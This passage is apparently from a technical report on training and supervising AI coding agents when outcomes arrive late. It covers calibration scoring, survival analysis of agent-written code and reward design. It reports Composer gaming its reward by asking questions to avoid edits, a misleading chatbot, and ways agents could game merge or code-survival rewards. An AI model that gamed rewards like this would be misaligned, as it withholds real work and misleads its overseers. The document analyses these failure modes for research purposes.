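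The developer can refit the index as newer versions produce outcomes, but the newest version will always have the fewest. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a proxy still works. For an agent, that means keeping some major versions in use long enough to compare their real outcomes.

### Training on users' immediate reactions

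Cursor's accounts of training on its users' behavior show both the appeal of fast signals and some of the ways they fail. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described training the company's autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

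$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions. Acceptance is a good measure of interruptions because the user experiences them immediately, but it is a less reliable measure of whether the accepted code works.

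Labels also depend on how long the system waits for a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup for training a code-completion model. The setup records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 15 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, the setup wrongly records a rejection, so this rule probably favors short, obvious completions.

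Cursor measures more than whether users accept edits from Composer, its coding agent. In a comparison reported in March 2026, training on user reactions increased how often the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is closer to the real outcome than whether a user accepts it, although a faulty edit can also stay if nobody notices the fault.

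Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Like the broken tool calls described earlier, this let it avoid being judged on its work. The autocomplete formula shows how such an incentive can arise. An edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, so doing nothing scores better. Doing nothing is sensible for autocomplete, but a user who assigns a hard task wants the agent to attempt it. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward.

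Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is plausible for behavior users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less so for hidden faults. The participants in the shopping study were also real people, and they rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until they learned what they had bought.

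Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that are visible when the agent hands over its work, but a user who approves a billing fix that same afternoon still wouldn't know whether it will work in the month-end run.

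## Confidence estimates learned from incomplete outcomes

An agent can also judge its own work by stating how likely a task is to succeed. Such forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% probability succeed. Developers can train for this by scoring each forecast against the recorded result, using a formula that gives honest forecasts the best expected score. But if late results are missing from the record, the agent learns to predict recorded results rather than actual ones.

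### What the score rewards when results are late

The most common formula is the *Brier score*, $(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-Y)^2] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when $c = p$. Statisticians call a score *proper* if, as here, no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

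Now suppose that silence counts as failure and that a share $F(w)$ of successes appears within the observation window $w$. The label is then 1 with probability $pF(w)$, so by the same algebra $pF(w)$ is the best forecast. If 60% of fixes succeed and half of those successes appear in time, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 on these labels, and the true probability of 60% scores 0.30 (lower is better). On the actual outcomes, 30% would score 0.33 and 60% would score 0.24. A calibration check won't reveal the error if the test labels come from the same window, because 30% of them will be marked as successes, which matches the forecast.

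Late failures make the agent overconfident instead. Suppose 40% of fixes fail, only half of those failures appear in time, and silence counts as success. The forecast that best matches the recorded outcomes is then an 80% chance of success, although the true rate is 60%. An agent told to ask for help whenever its confidence falls below 75% would never ask.

If $F(w)$ is the same for every task, the forecasts are still in the right order, and a developer who knows $F(w)$ can correct them by dividing by it. If $F(w)$ varies between tasks, the order can be wrong too. For example, a slow task with an 80% chance of success gets a forecast of 40% if half of its successes are visible, while a quick task with a 50% chance of success gets 45% if 90% of its successes are visible.

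#### Giving more weight to cases with long follow-up

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test survival predictions, because patients drop out of studies. Their usual remedy, *inverse probability of censoring weighting*, gives extra weight to cases with long follow-up, to make up for similar cases that dropped out. Let $c$ be the forecast probability of a success within $t$ days, and let $G(s)$ be the probability that follow-up lasts longer than $s$ days. The weighted score of a case is

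$$\begin{cases} (1-c)^2/G(T) & \text{if a success appeared on day } T \le t \\ c^2/G(t) & \text{if follow-up passed day } t \text{ without a success} \\ 0 & \text{if follow-up ended earlier without a success.} \end{cases}$$

*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that this has the same expected value as the ordinary Brier score on complete data, provided the analyst knows $G$.

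Suppose that of 1,000 fixes, 300 succeed by day 5, another 300 succeed between days 10 and 30, and 400 never do. On day 10, the company stops following a random half of the 700 that have not yet succeeded. It then has 300 early successes, 150 late ones, 200 confirmed failures and 350 open cases. Counting the open cases as failures gives a success rate of 45%, and leaving them out gives 69%. The weighted score counts each late success and each confirmed failure twice, because the company followed only half of those cases long enough to see the outcome. The best forecast under this score is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which matches the true success rate.

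The method needs some cases to be followed for at least as long as the forecast horizon. If the company closed every case on day 14, $G(30)$ would be zero. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) shows that with a fixed cutoff, the Brier score remains proper for horizons before the cutoff but carries no information about later ones.

The length of follow-up must also be unrelated to the outcome. According to *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025), the standard estimate of $G$ relies on this assumption and can be biased when it fails. Using one $G$ for all tasks can cause errors even when follow-up differs only between known types of task. Suppose routine tasks succeed 80% of the time and the company follows 90% of them to the end, while unusual tasks succeed 40% of the time and the company follows 50%. If all successes appear early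 and the analyst uses the average of 0.7 for both types, the forecasts that score best are 76% for routine tasks and 48% for unusual ones. A separate $G$ for each type would give the correct 80% and 40%. In simulations from *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), a wrong forecast scored better than the true one when censoring depended on the features of the case.

Separate weights don't help if dissatisfied customers are the ones who leave. The developer would have to know how often customers leave after an unrecorded failure.

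### Questions that can resolve early only one way

Late results can also affect which cases enter the data. In forecasting, for example, testing a model on questions about the future can take years, so researchers usually use past questions with known answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this selection can give the answers away. A question like "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve before 2030 only if X happens.

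Suppose 1,000 questions have a five-year deadline and 200 of them will end in "yes", spread evenly over the five years. After one year, 40 questions have resolved, all of them as "yes", and 960 are still open. The recorded "yes" rate is 100% whatever the true rate, as is the recorded success rate of an agent when only successes produce a signal. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to answer "yes" to any question with a distant deadline.

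The leak can also reveal that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher uses this question for a test in 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Paleka and colleagues found early-resolved questions in two published datasets, making up at least 3.8% of one and at least 10% of the other. If an honest forecaster would give each of these questions a 20% chance, its Brier score on them is 0.64, while answering "yes" to all of them scores 0. When they make up 10% of a dataset, answering "yes" to them improves the average score by 0.064, about a quarter of the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question.

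The proposed fix is to keep only questions for which a researcher could check every possible answer at the time of the test. This leaves fewer questions, but it removes the leak. Agent developers need the same rule for questions such as "Will this ticket reopen within 30 days?" Before day 30, that question can resolve only as "yes", so a dataset of questions resolved by day 10 contains only failures, the tickets that reopened. The developer should instead take every ticket that closed in a given month, such as March, and wait until the end of April before using any of them.

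Writing questions about past events from news articles leaves gaps that are harder to see, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down early in the year. Journalists stop writing about it, so few people will later write a question about its autumn revenue, for which the correct answer is zero. Test tasks drawn from completed software projects have a similar gap, since they leave out abandoned projects.

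#### Averaging over time

Early resolution can distort scores even when every question eventually counts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examine a rule that Good Judgment Open and other platforms used, which averages a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. The expected score for stating $c$ in those weeks, and zero afterward, is

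$$0.1\,(1-c)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 74\%$, although the true probability is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen's solution is to divide by the full planned period even if the question resolves early. Both terms then contain the factor 2/52, and the best forecast is 10% again.

An agent that states its confidence at every step could have the same problem. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, successes take 7 steps and failures run to a limit of 30. If the developer averages the score over each attempt's steps, the first step gets a weight of 1/7 in a success and 1/30 in a failure. Stating 52% confidence at the first step then scores best, although only 20% of attempts succeed. Giving every step the same weight, whatever the length of the attempt, avoids this.

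### Agents that predict their own success

Studies of agents' confidence commonly use two measures. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups forecasts into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts. *AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC in the advertising studies, is the probability that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. An agent that always states the average success rate has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

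*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' confidence can predict early in a task that they will fail. Five open-weight models searched the web to answer research questions from three benchmarks, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Across the 15 pairs of model and benchmark, confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70, and combining five measures didn't help.

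Li and colleagues' explanation is *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence in an abandoned search poorly predicts whether the final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This difference can't be used as a warning signal during an attempt because nobody knows at the time which switch will be the last.

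The results on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, are also consistent with the path-switching explanation. Commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a bad search. Only half of the attempts contained a switch, and the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

The calibration figures are harder to interpret because, in the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, and a useful search can be part of a failed attempt. Halfway through the research tasks, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.46, but overconfidence may not explain the whole gap. In a check with one model on two benchmarks, the researchers also asked about the final answer. Early confidence was still a weak predictor, so the AUROC result is more reliable than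 the 77% figure. Even in these alternative prompts, they asked for the chance of success on the current path, which the agent often abandoned later.

#### Training confidence on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to make better forecasts. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states the probability $c$ that the whole episode will succeed. Once the episode ends with outcome $Y$, every step earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$ for its forecast, in addition to the reward for success. The training uses GRPO with groups of six attempts per task, so it needs no extra labels.

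Four versions of this reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in live training of a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the household simulation. Hathidara notes that much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 5% of steps belonged to successful episodes. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always stating the average success rate would have scored about the same.

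The first three steps give better evidence of real foresight. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% led to success, compared with 49% before training and about 20% for all early steps.

Hathidara also compared the agent's confidence across attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones, but the agent did get better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts within a task rose by 0.07 in the first three steps, but only to about 0.51. A control version trained without the forecast reward reached about 0.52, so the gain may be unrelated to calibration.

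Another experiment trained the model on recorded episodes and compared its confidence with a predictor that used only step number and output length. The table shows AUROC over all steps. The last column shows how well confidence predicts success after removing the part explained by step number and output length.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence, adjusted |
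|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The simple predictor beat the trained agent on two of the three environments. The adjusted figures show that the agent had learned something beyond what the simple predictor captures, although the WebShop test included only about 20 steps from successful episodes.

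Combining the two rewards has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If the agent states a confidence of $c$, a success earns $1 + 1-(1-c)^2$ and a failure earns $1-c^2$, a difference of $2c$. Success earns only 0.1 more than failure at 5% confidence, but 1.8 more at 90%. Training therefore gives the agent little incentive to solve tasks it expects to fail, and even less if late successes have made it too pessimistic. Hathidara's ALFWorld agents showed no sign of harm, with success rates of 19–20% before and after training, but they trained for only 120 rounds.

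#### Attempts that hit the limit

The step number predicts success so well partly because of how episodes end in Hathidara's experiments. Live episodes are limited to 30 steps, and any that reach the limit without solving the task count as failures. On ALFWorld, about 20% of the untrained agent's episodes succeeded but only 5.7% of its steps came from those episodes, so failures were on average about four times as long as successes. An episode that has reached a late step is therefore more likely to fail, whatever the agent is doing.

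The limit is also an observation window measured in steps. The agent learns the probability of success within 30 steps, which is $pF(30)$ in the notation above. Suppose an agent at step 25 has a 50% chance of eventually solving the task but only a 10% chance of solving it in the next five steps. The correct forecast under the 30-step limit is 10%, which would be far too low for a user who allows 100 steps.

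Li and colleagues limited attempts to 80 tool calls and don't say how they scored attempts that reached the limit. If they counted these as failures, some of the AUROC of 0.85 may come from agents that reported low confidence at the last step because they were still searching. The AUROC would then partly measure whether an agent had finished, which a developer can see without asking the agent how confident it is.

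#### Why the two studies differ

Training explains part of the difference between the studies, since Li and colleagues used models without further training and Hathidara rewarded accurate forecasts. But Hathidara's untrained agent already had an AUROC of 0.69 in its first three steps, so differences in the tasks and in the question the prompt asked probably matter too. A household task may look easy or hard from the start, while a research question can seem hopeless until a search finds the right page.

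The results agree more closely after controlling for task difficulty. Li and colleagues grouped one model's BrowseComp attempts by whether the question was hard, medium or easy. Just before the last switch, the AUROC within these groups was between 0.49 and 0.57. For Hathidara's trained agents, the AUROC among attempts at the same task was between 0.59 and 0.66. In both studies, the agent's early confidence was a poor guide to which of several attempts at a similar task would succeed. GRPO depends on this comparison, so early confidence would be a weak substitute for a late reward.

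Another model may judge an unfinished attempt better than the agent does. Li and colleagues had a second model look for repeated failed searches in the same agent's BrowseComp attempts. Halfway through, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 against 0.81.

### Forecasts from the whole attempt

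A developer can also train a separate calibrator on the agent's finished attempts without changing the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computes 48 features from the token probabilities in an attempt, including how confidence changes from step to step and how much it varies within a step. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these features.

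On 3,446 attempts from seven benchmarks, the calibrator had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. Five features that describe only the number of steps and tokens reached an AUROC of 0.78 on their own. Pooling the benchmarks also raises the AUROC, because some are much easier than others. With a separate calibrator for each benchmark, the average AUROC was only 0.72.

Moving a calibrator to new tasks can make its probabilities much less accurate without affecting how well it ranks answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, a calibrator trained on the easier MMLU-Pro had the same AUROC as one trained on the exam itself, 0.64, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the one trained on the exam. Changing the observation window could have a similar effect, because it also changes the fraction of outcomes labeled as successes.

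These experiments all used questions with known answers, so none of them tested the method with late labels. But the method needs unusually little data. Zhang and colleagues used at most 500 attempts per benchmark, and in tests with 100 to 400 attempts their simple model was more stable than neural networks. A developer who can't wait for the outcome of every task could track 500 randomly chosen tasks until they finish and fit the calibrator to those. A sample of that size would also give the overall success rate to within about 4 percentage points. The developer would still have to collect new outcomes for the calibrator whenever training changed how the agent fails.

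## Defects found after the work was accepted

Researchers have measured late failures most closely in software written by coding agents, because public projects keep a dated record of every edit. A contributor, human or agent, submits a set of edits called a *pull request*. Automated tests usually check it, and a maintainer may review it, before it is accepted and *merged* into the project. The test results and the merge often come within minutes or days, but a fault can surface months later, when someone first uses the code in a way that no test covered, or never be found.

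### Defect rates from unequal follow-up

Suppose a team has merged 100 pull requests from an agent. It has followed 60 of them for 90 days and the other 40 for only 30 days. Ten of the 100 showed a defect by day 30, of which 6 were older pull requests and 4 were recent ones. Of the 54 older pull requests that were still clean, 9 showed a defect by day 90. Dividing all 19 defects by 100 gives a defect rate of 19%. This is too low because the calculation treats the 36 clean recent pull requests as if they had already reached day 90 without a defect.

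The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, a standard tool in medical statistics, takes each period separately and uses only the cases still under observation. In the example, 90 of 100 pull requests got through the first 30 days, and 45 of 54 got through the next 60. The chance of getting through both periods is 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75, so the 90-day defect rate is 25%. In general, if $d_i$ defects appear at time $t_i$ among $n_i$ cases that are still clean and under observation, the chance of staying clean beyond time $t$ is

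$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Leaving out the 36 open cases but keeping all 19 defects would give a defect rate of 19 out of 64, or 30%. That is too high, because recent pull requests would count only if they had failed.

The estimate assumes that the recent pull requests will fail between days 30 and 90 at the same rate as the older ones did, which may not be true if a newer version of the agent wrote them. The estimate also doesn't cover defects that appear after day 90.

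Researchers often compare two groups with the *hazard ratio*, which is one group's failure rate at each moment divided by the other's, counting only cases that haven't failed yet. If 2 in 1,000 still-clean human pull requests show a defect on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 3 in 1,000 still-clean agent pull requests do. If the ratio stays constant and 25% of human pull requests show a defect by day 90, then $1 - 0.75^{1.5}$, or 35%, of agent pull requests do.

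Code can also be deleted before anyone finds a fault in it. Suppose a redesign deletes 50 of 100 lines, and bug fixes later change 10 of the remaining 50. Treating the deleted lines as censored gives a bug-fix rate of 20%, which estimates what would have happened without the redesign. But bug fixes changed only 10% of the original lines. *Competing-risks* methods estimate this second figure, which is the right one for predicting a project's repair work. The 20% figure better reflects the quality of the agent's code, provided the deleted lines were no better or worse than the others.

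### Does agent code need more repair?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests, about half of them from agents, in 215 open-source projects. The study recorded when someone first edited or deleted each line, with at least five months of follow-up. When each pull request counted equally, agent lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83 compared with human lines in the same project (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so they tended to last longer. When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

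Weighting matters this much because a few pull requests are very large. If one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody changes, then 91% of the lines have changed but 99% of the pull requests have not.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines that 182 projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026, and also looked at why people changed them. The hazard ratio for any change, comparing agent lines with human lines, was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45), again compatible with no difference. For corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). By day 180, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

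In the same data, a smaller share of agent lines than human lines had been changed by the end of the study (24% against 34%). Agent lines were younger on average and so had less time to change, which probably explains part of the gap between these raw totals and the hazard ratio.

Xia and Miller also ran automated security scanners. Agent code had 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings per line as human code, but its rate of security fixes was not clearly higher (hazard ratio 1.20, interval 0.82 to 1.75). This difference could arise because some warnings were false alarms, or because some were real weaknesses that nobody had found yet.

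#### Studies with shorter windows

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one. A language model checked each candidate, and a human check confirmed about 90% of the fixes it identified. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (1.10 to 2.39).

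Those percentages leave out pull requests with less than 30 days of follow-up. Kaplan–Meier estimates that included them were 4.5% for agents and about 2.6% for humans, so the newest pull requests probably attracted fixes faster than the older ones.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often pull requests were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. The low rate for Codex may partly reflect where people used it. The comparison included 17,756 Codex pull requests, but the projects that supplied the human ones contained only 9,750 agent pull requests, so many of the Codex ones came from other projects. Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages, which misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert.

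Popescu and colleagues used the shortest windows, checking code after three days, one week and three weeks. Human contributions kept all their lines slightly more often than contributions from any agent tested. In *Will It Survive?*, by contrast, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterward, so that study would have found no difference if it had stopped at two weeks.

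### One dataset, 88 analyses

The same team then tested how much such results depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed their data in 88 ways, varying how they tracked a line, which files they included, what they counted as a change, how they weighted pull requests, and whether they compared code across projects or only within them. Half of the analyses covered Devin, and the rest covered agents that a developer supervises more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

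The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses and was changed sooner in one. The other 19 showed no significant difference. Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels of the pull requests 500 times and rarely saw so many results in one direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot.

For Devin, the result depended on how the analysis estimated uncertainty. When it treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Only 3 did when it accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, and shuffling the labels often produced as many.

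Accounting for dependence between lines makes a large difference because a single commit can change thousands of lines at once. In one analysis, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and from 0.43 to 1.89 when they were not. It is also easy to mistakenly treat reward labels as independent. Ten thousand labels from 30 customers may contain little more information than 30 separate results if each customer's tasks tend to succeed or fail together.

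None of the 22 comparisons within projects showed a difference between Devin's code and human code, but this is weak evidence that no difference exists. Only 31 projects contained both, and the main comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

#### What a longer window changes

Rahman and colleagues also varied the observation window for Devin. The table shows the results across projects, allowing for correlation within each project.

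| Pull requests included | Follow-up used | Number | Median hazard ratio | Analyses finding "changed sooner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All available | 412 | 1.16 | 3 of 22 |
| At least 8 months old | All available | 270 | 1.28 | 8 of 22 |
| At least 8 months old | First 240 days | 270 | 1.24 | 4 of 22 |
| At least 8 months old | First 150 days | 270 | 1.29 | 5 of 22 |
| At least 10 months old | First 300 days | 125 | 1.43 | 5 of 22 |

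Devin's hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70 when the analysis required eight months of follow-up, mainly because the sample changed rather than because its code did worse over time. The requirement removed the 142 newest pull requests, one of which had added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the study. Less than 5% of those lines had changed, and the analysis counted every line equally. The ratio was almost the same, 1.72, when the analysis used only the first 150 days of the remaining pull requests, so the longer follow-up had little effect.

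The length of follow-up can still affect other comparisons. At day 30, 11–12% of agent lines had changed, compared with 9.6% of human lines. The rates crossed around days 45 to 60, and for most of the following months more of the human code had changed. These differences were not statistically significant, but a one-month study and a five-month study of the same code could give opposite results.

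It is still unclear whether agent code needed more bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was significant. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked individual fixes, and their results support Xia and Miller's finding. Agent code from this period therefore probably needed somewhat more repair, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and newer agents may do better or worse.

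### An edited line is not a defect

A line can change because someone added a feature, renamed a variable or reformatted a file. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about a quarter of the commits that modified code fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. Of the edits to a line's content, 19% changed only spaces or indentation. One commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automated style check, and a keyword rule would count it as a bug fix because its message began with "fix".

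A later bug fix to the same file usually doesn't repair the earlier change. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' full set of agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the agent's change.

Code that goes unchanged may still have defects that nobody has noticed because few people use that part of the program. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent edits predicted whether it would change (AUC 0.78) better than the words in its code did (0.70). How long a line survives therefore largely reflects how active that part of the project is.

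The study also tested whether agent code lasts longer only because its defects take longer to surface, on the reasoning that bug fixes would then make up a larger share of the changes to agent code. The shares were similar when changes were classified by keyword rules, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code. But a fault that nobody has found causes no edit, so this test can only detect faults that surface within the window.

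### How long to wait before calling a change clean

Research on *defect prediction* dealt with this problem before coding agents existed. When a programmer submits a change, defect prediction models estimate whether it will introduce a defect. The models learn from past changes, whose labels arrive late. The field calls this delay *verification latency*. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) measured the delay in ten open-source projects.

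*IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual labeling rule. If someone traces a defect to a change during a fixed waiting period, the change immediately becomes a "defective" example. Otherwise, it becomes a "clean" example when the period ends. If someone finds a defect in it after that, the label switches to defective.

*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023), by Cabral and colleagues, reports that defects took from one day to over 11 years to find. The median delays were typically close to or below 90 days, and the team considered 90 days a good compromise for how long to wait before labeling a change clean. If the median is 90 days, that wait misses half of the defects. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are defective. After 90 days, 10 have been found and the other 10 are among the 90 changes labeled clean, so 11% of the clean labels are wrong. The true share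 is probably higher, because the median leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) points out that late discovery can make defective code look clean but never the reverse. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) reports that these mistaken labels make models miss more defects, and that tests using them often fail to identify the best model. Removing the most recent software releases from the data helped, because their defects had the least time to surface.

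Waiting longer gives more accurate labels but older examples, which is a problem if the causes of defects change. Cabral and Minku note in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* that late labels can make such changes harder to handle. At Cursor's fastest pace, a 90-day wait would mean learning from examples produced by a model 432 versions old.

The right waiting period also depends on the purpose of the labels. Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, tested this on 13 projects. For a study of past data, a minimum wait of 15 days was enough to keep estimated performance within 3% of true performance, because most changes in the data were much older than that. The choice of period matters much more in continuous monitoring, where each change enters the record as soon as its waiting period ends.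 Shorter waits usually gave more valid results there, because newer examples better reflected the current situation. Training an agent is closer to continuous monitoring, because the newest versions matter most and have had the least follow-up.

A sudden rise in volume can also distort the mix of labels, as in the earlier example of ad clicks. Suppose a project merges 100 changes a day, of which 10 show a defect the next day and 90 are clean. While volume is steady, 10% of the labels arriving each day are defective. If the agent starts producing 200 changes a day, 20 defective labels soon arrive each day, but still only 90 clean ones, because those are for changes merged 90 days earlier. The share of defective labels rises to 18% although the agent is no worse. A developer can avoid this by grouping changes by the day they were merged, not the day their labels arrived.

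### What a reward for merged code would teach

A reward for passing tests is the same for two solutions that differ only in cases no test covers. Suppose a quick patch passes the tests 90% of the time, but only 60% of passing patches last. A careful repair passes 80% of the time, and 95% of passing repairs last. The quick patch earns a higher average reward, but it produces a lasting fix only 54% of the time, compared with 76% for the careful repair.

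A reward for merging a pull request adds a reviewer's judgment only if someone reviewed it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. Xia and Miller found that agent code was changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share merged without review. This is a correlation, but it suggests that merges are less informative in projects where more pull requests skip review.

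Counting merges can reward mistakes. If an agent merges a faulty change and then a repair, it earns two rewards, while a correct first attempt earns one. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent code came from the agent that wrote it. A developer could prevent the double reward by scoring the original task once, after its follow-up period.

An agent rewarded for code that stays unchanged could also improve its score by putting code in new files, adding tests that nobody needs or writing code that nobody uses. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in newly created files and in test files tended to stay unchanged longer than other lines, with hazard ratios of 0.57 and 0.59.

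A better label would be "merged, with no verified fix within 30 days". Waiting only seven days would miss about half of these fixes, because half of those in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study arrived after the first week. But the 30-day label differs from "merged" in only about 4% of cases, so it provides few examples of late failure for training.

Feedback from defects found after merging also fits poorly with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A real project normally merges at most one of them, and the others never reach users, so nobody learns whether they would have failed later. Records of merged code are therefore more useful for training a reward model to score all the attempts. But that model would learn only from accepted work, so its scores for attempts a reviewer would have rejected could be far off.

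## Supervising long tasks with incomplete results

A team that needs 90 days to learn whether merged code is sound still has to decide this week whether the agent should keep writing code. The same problem arises whenever a manager, a safety team or another model supervises long tasks.

### Counting open cases separately

A supervisor can start by using "unresolved" as a third label alongside "success" and "failure", and recording the age of each task. Suppose an agent has started 1,000 tasks, of which 600 have succeeded, 100 have failed and 300 are still open. The eventual success rate will be between 60%, if every open task fails, and 90%, if they all succeed.

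These bounds hold however the open cases turn out, as long as the recorded results are final. If 5% of the recorded successes later prove to be failures, the lower bound drops to 57%.

The ages of the cases can narrow the range. Suppose the same 1,000 tasks break down like this:

| Started | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Open | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the last 7 days | 250 | 70 | 10 | 170 | 28–96% |
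| 8–30 days ago | 350 | 210 | 30 | 110 | 60–91% |
| More than 30 days ago | 400 | 320 | 60 | 20 | 80–85% |

If the newer tasks resemble the older ones, the overall success rate is probably also close to 80–85%, or 76–88% after allowing for sampling error in the 400 oldest tasks. This inference fails if the company switched to a new version of the agent last week. In that case, the only evidence about the new version is in the first row, which is compatible with almost any success rate.

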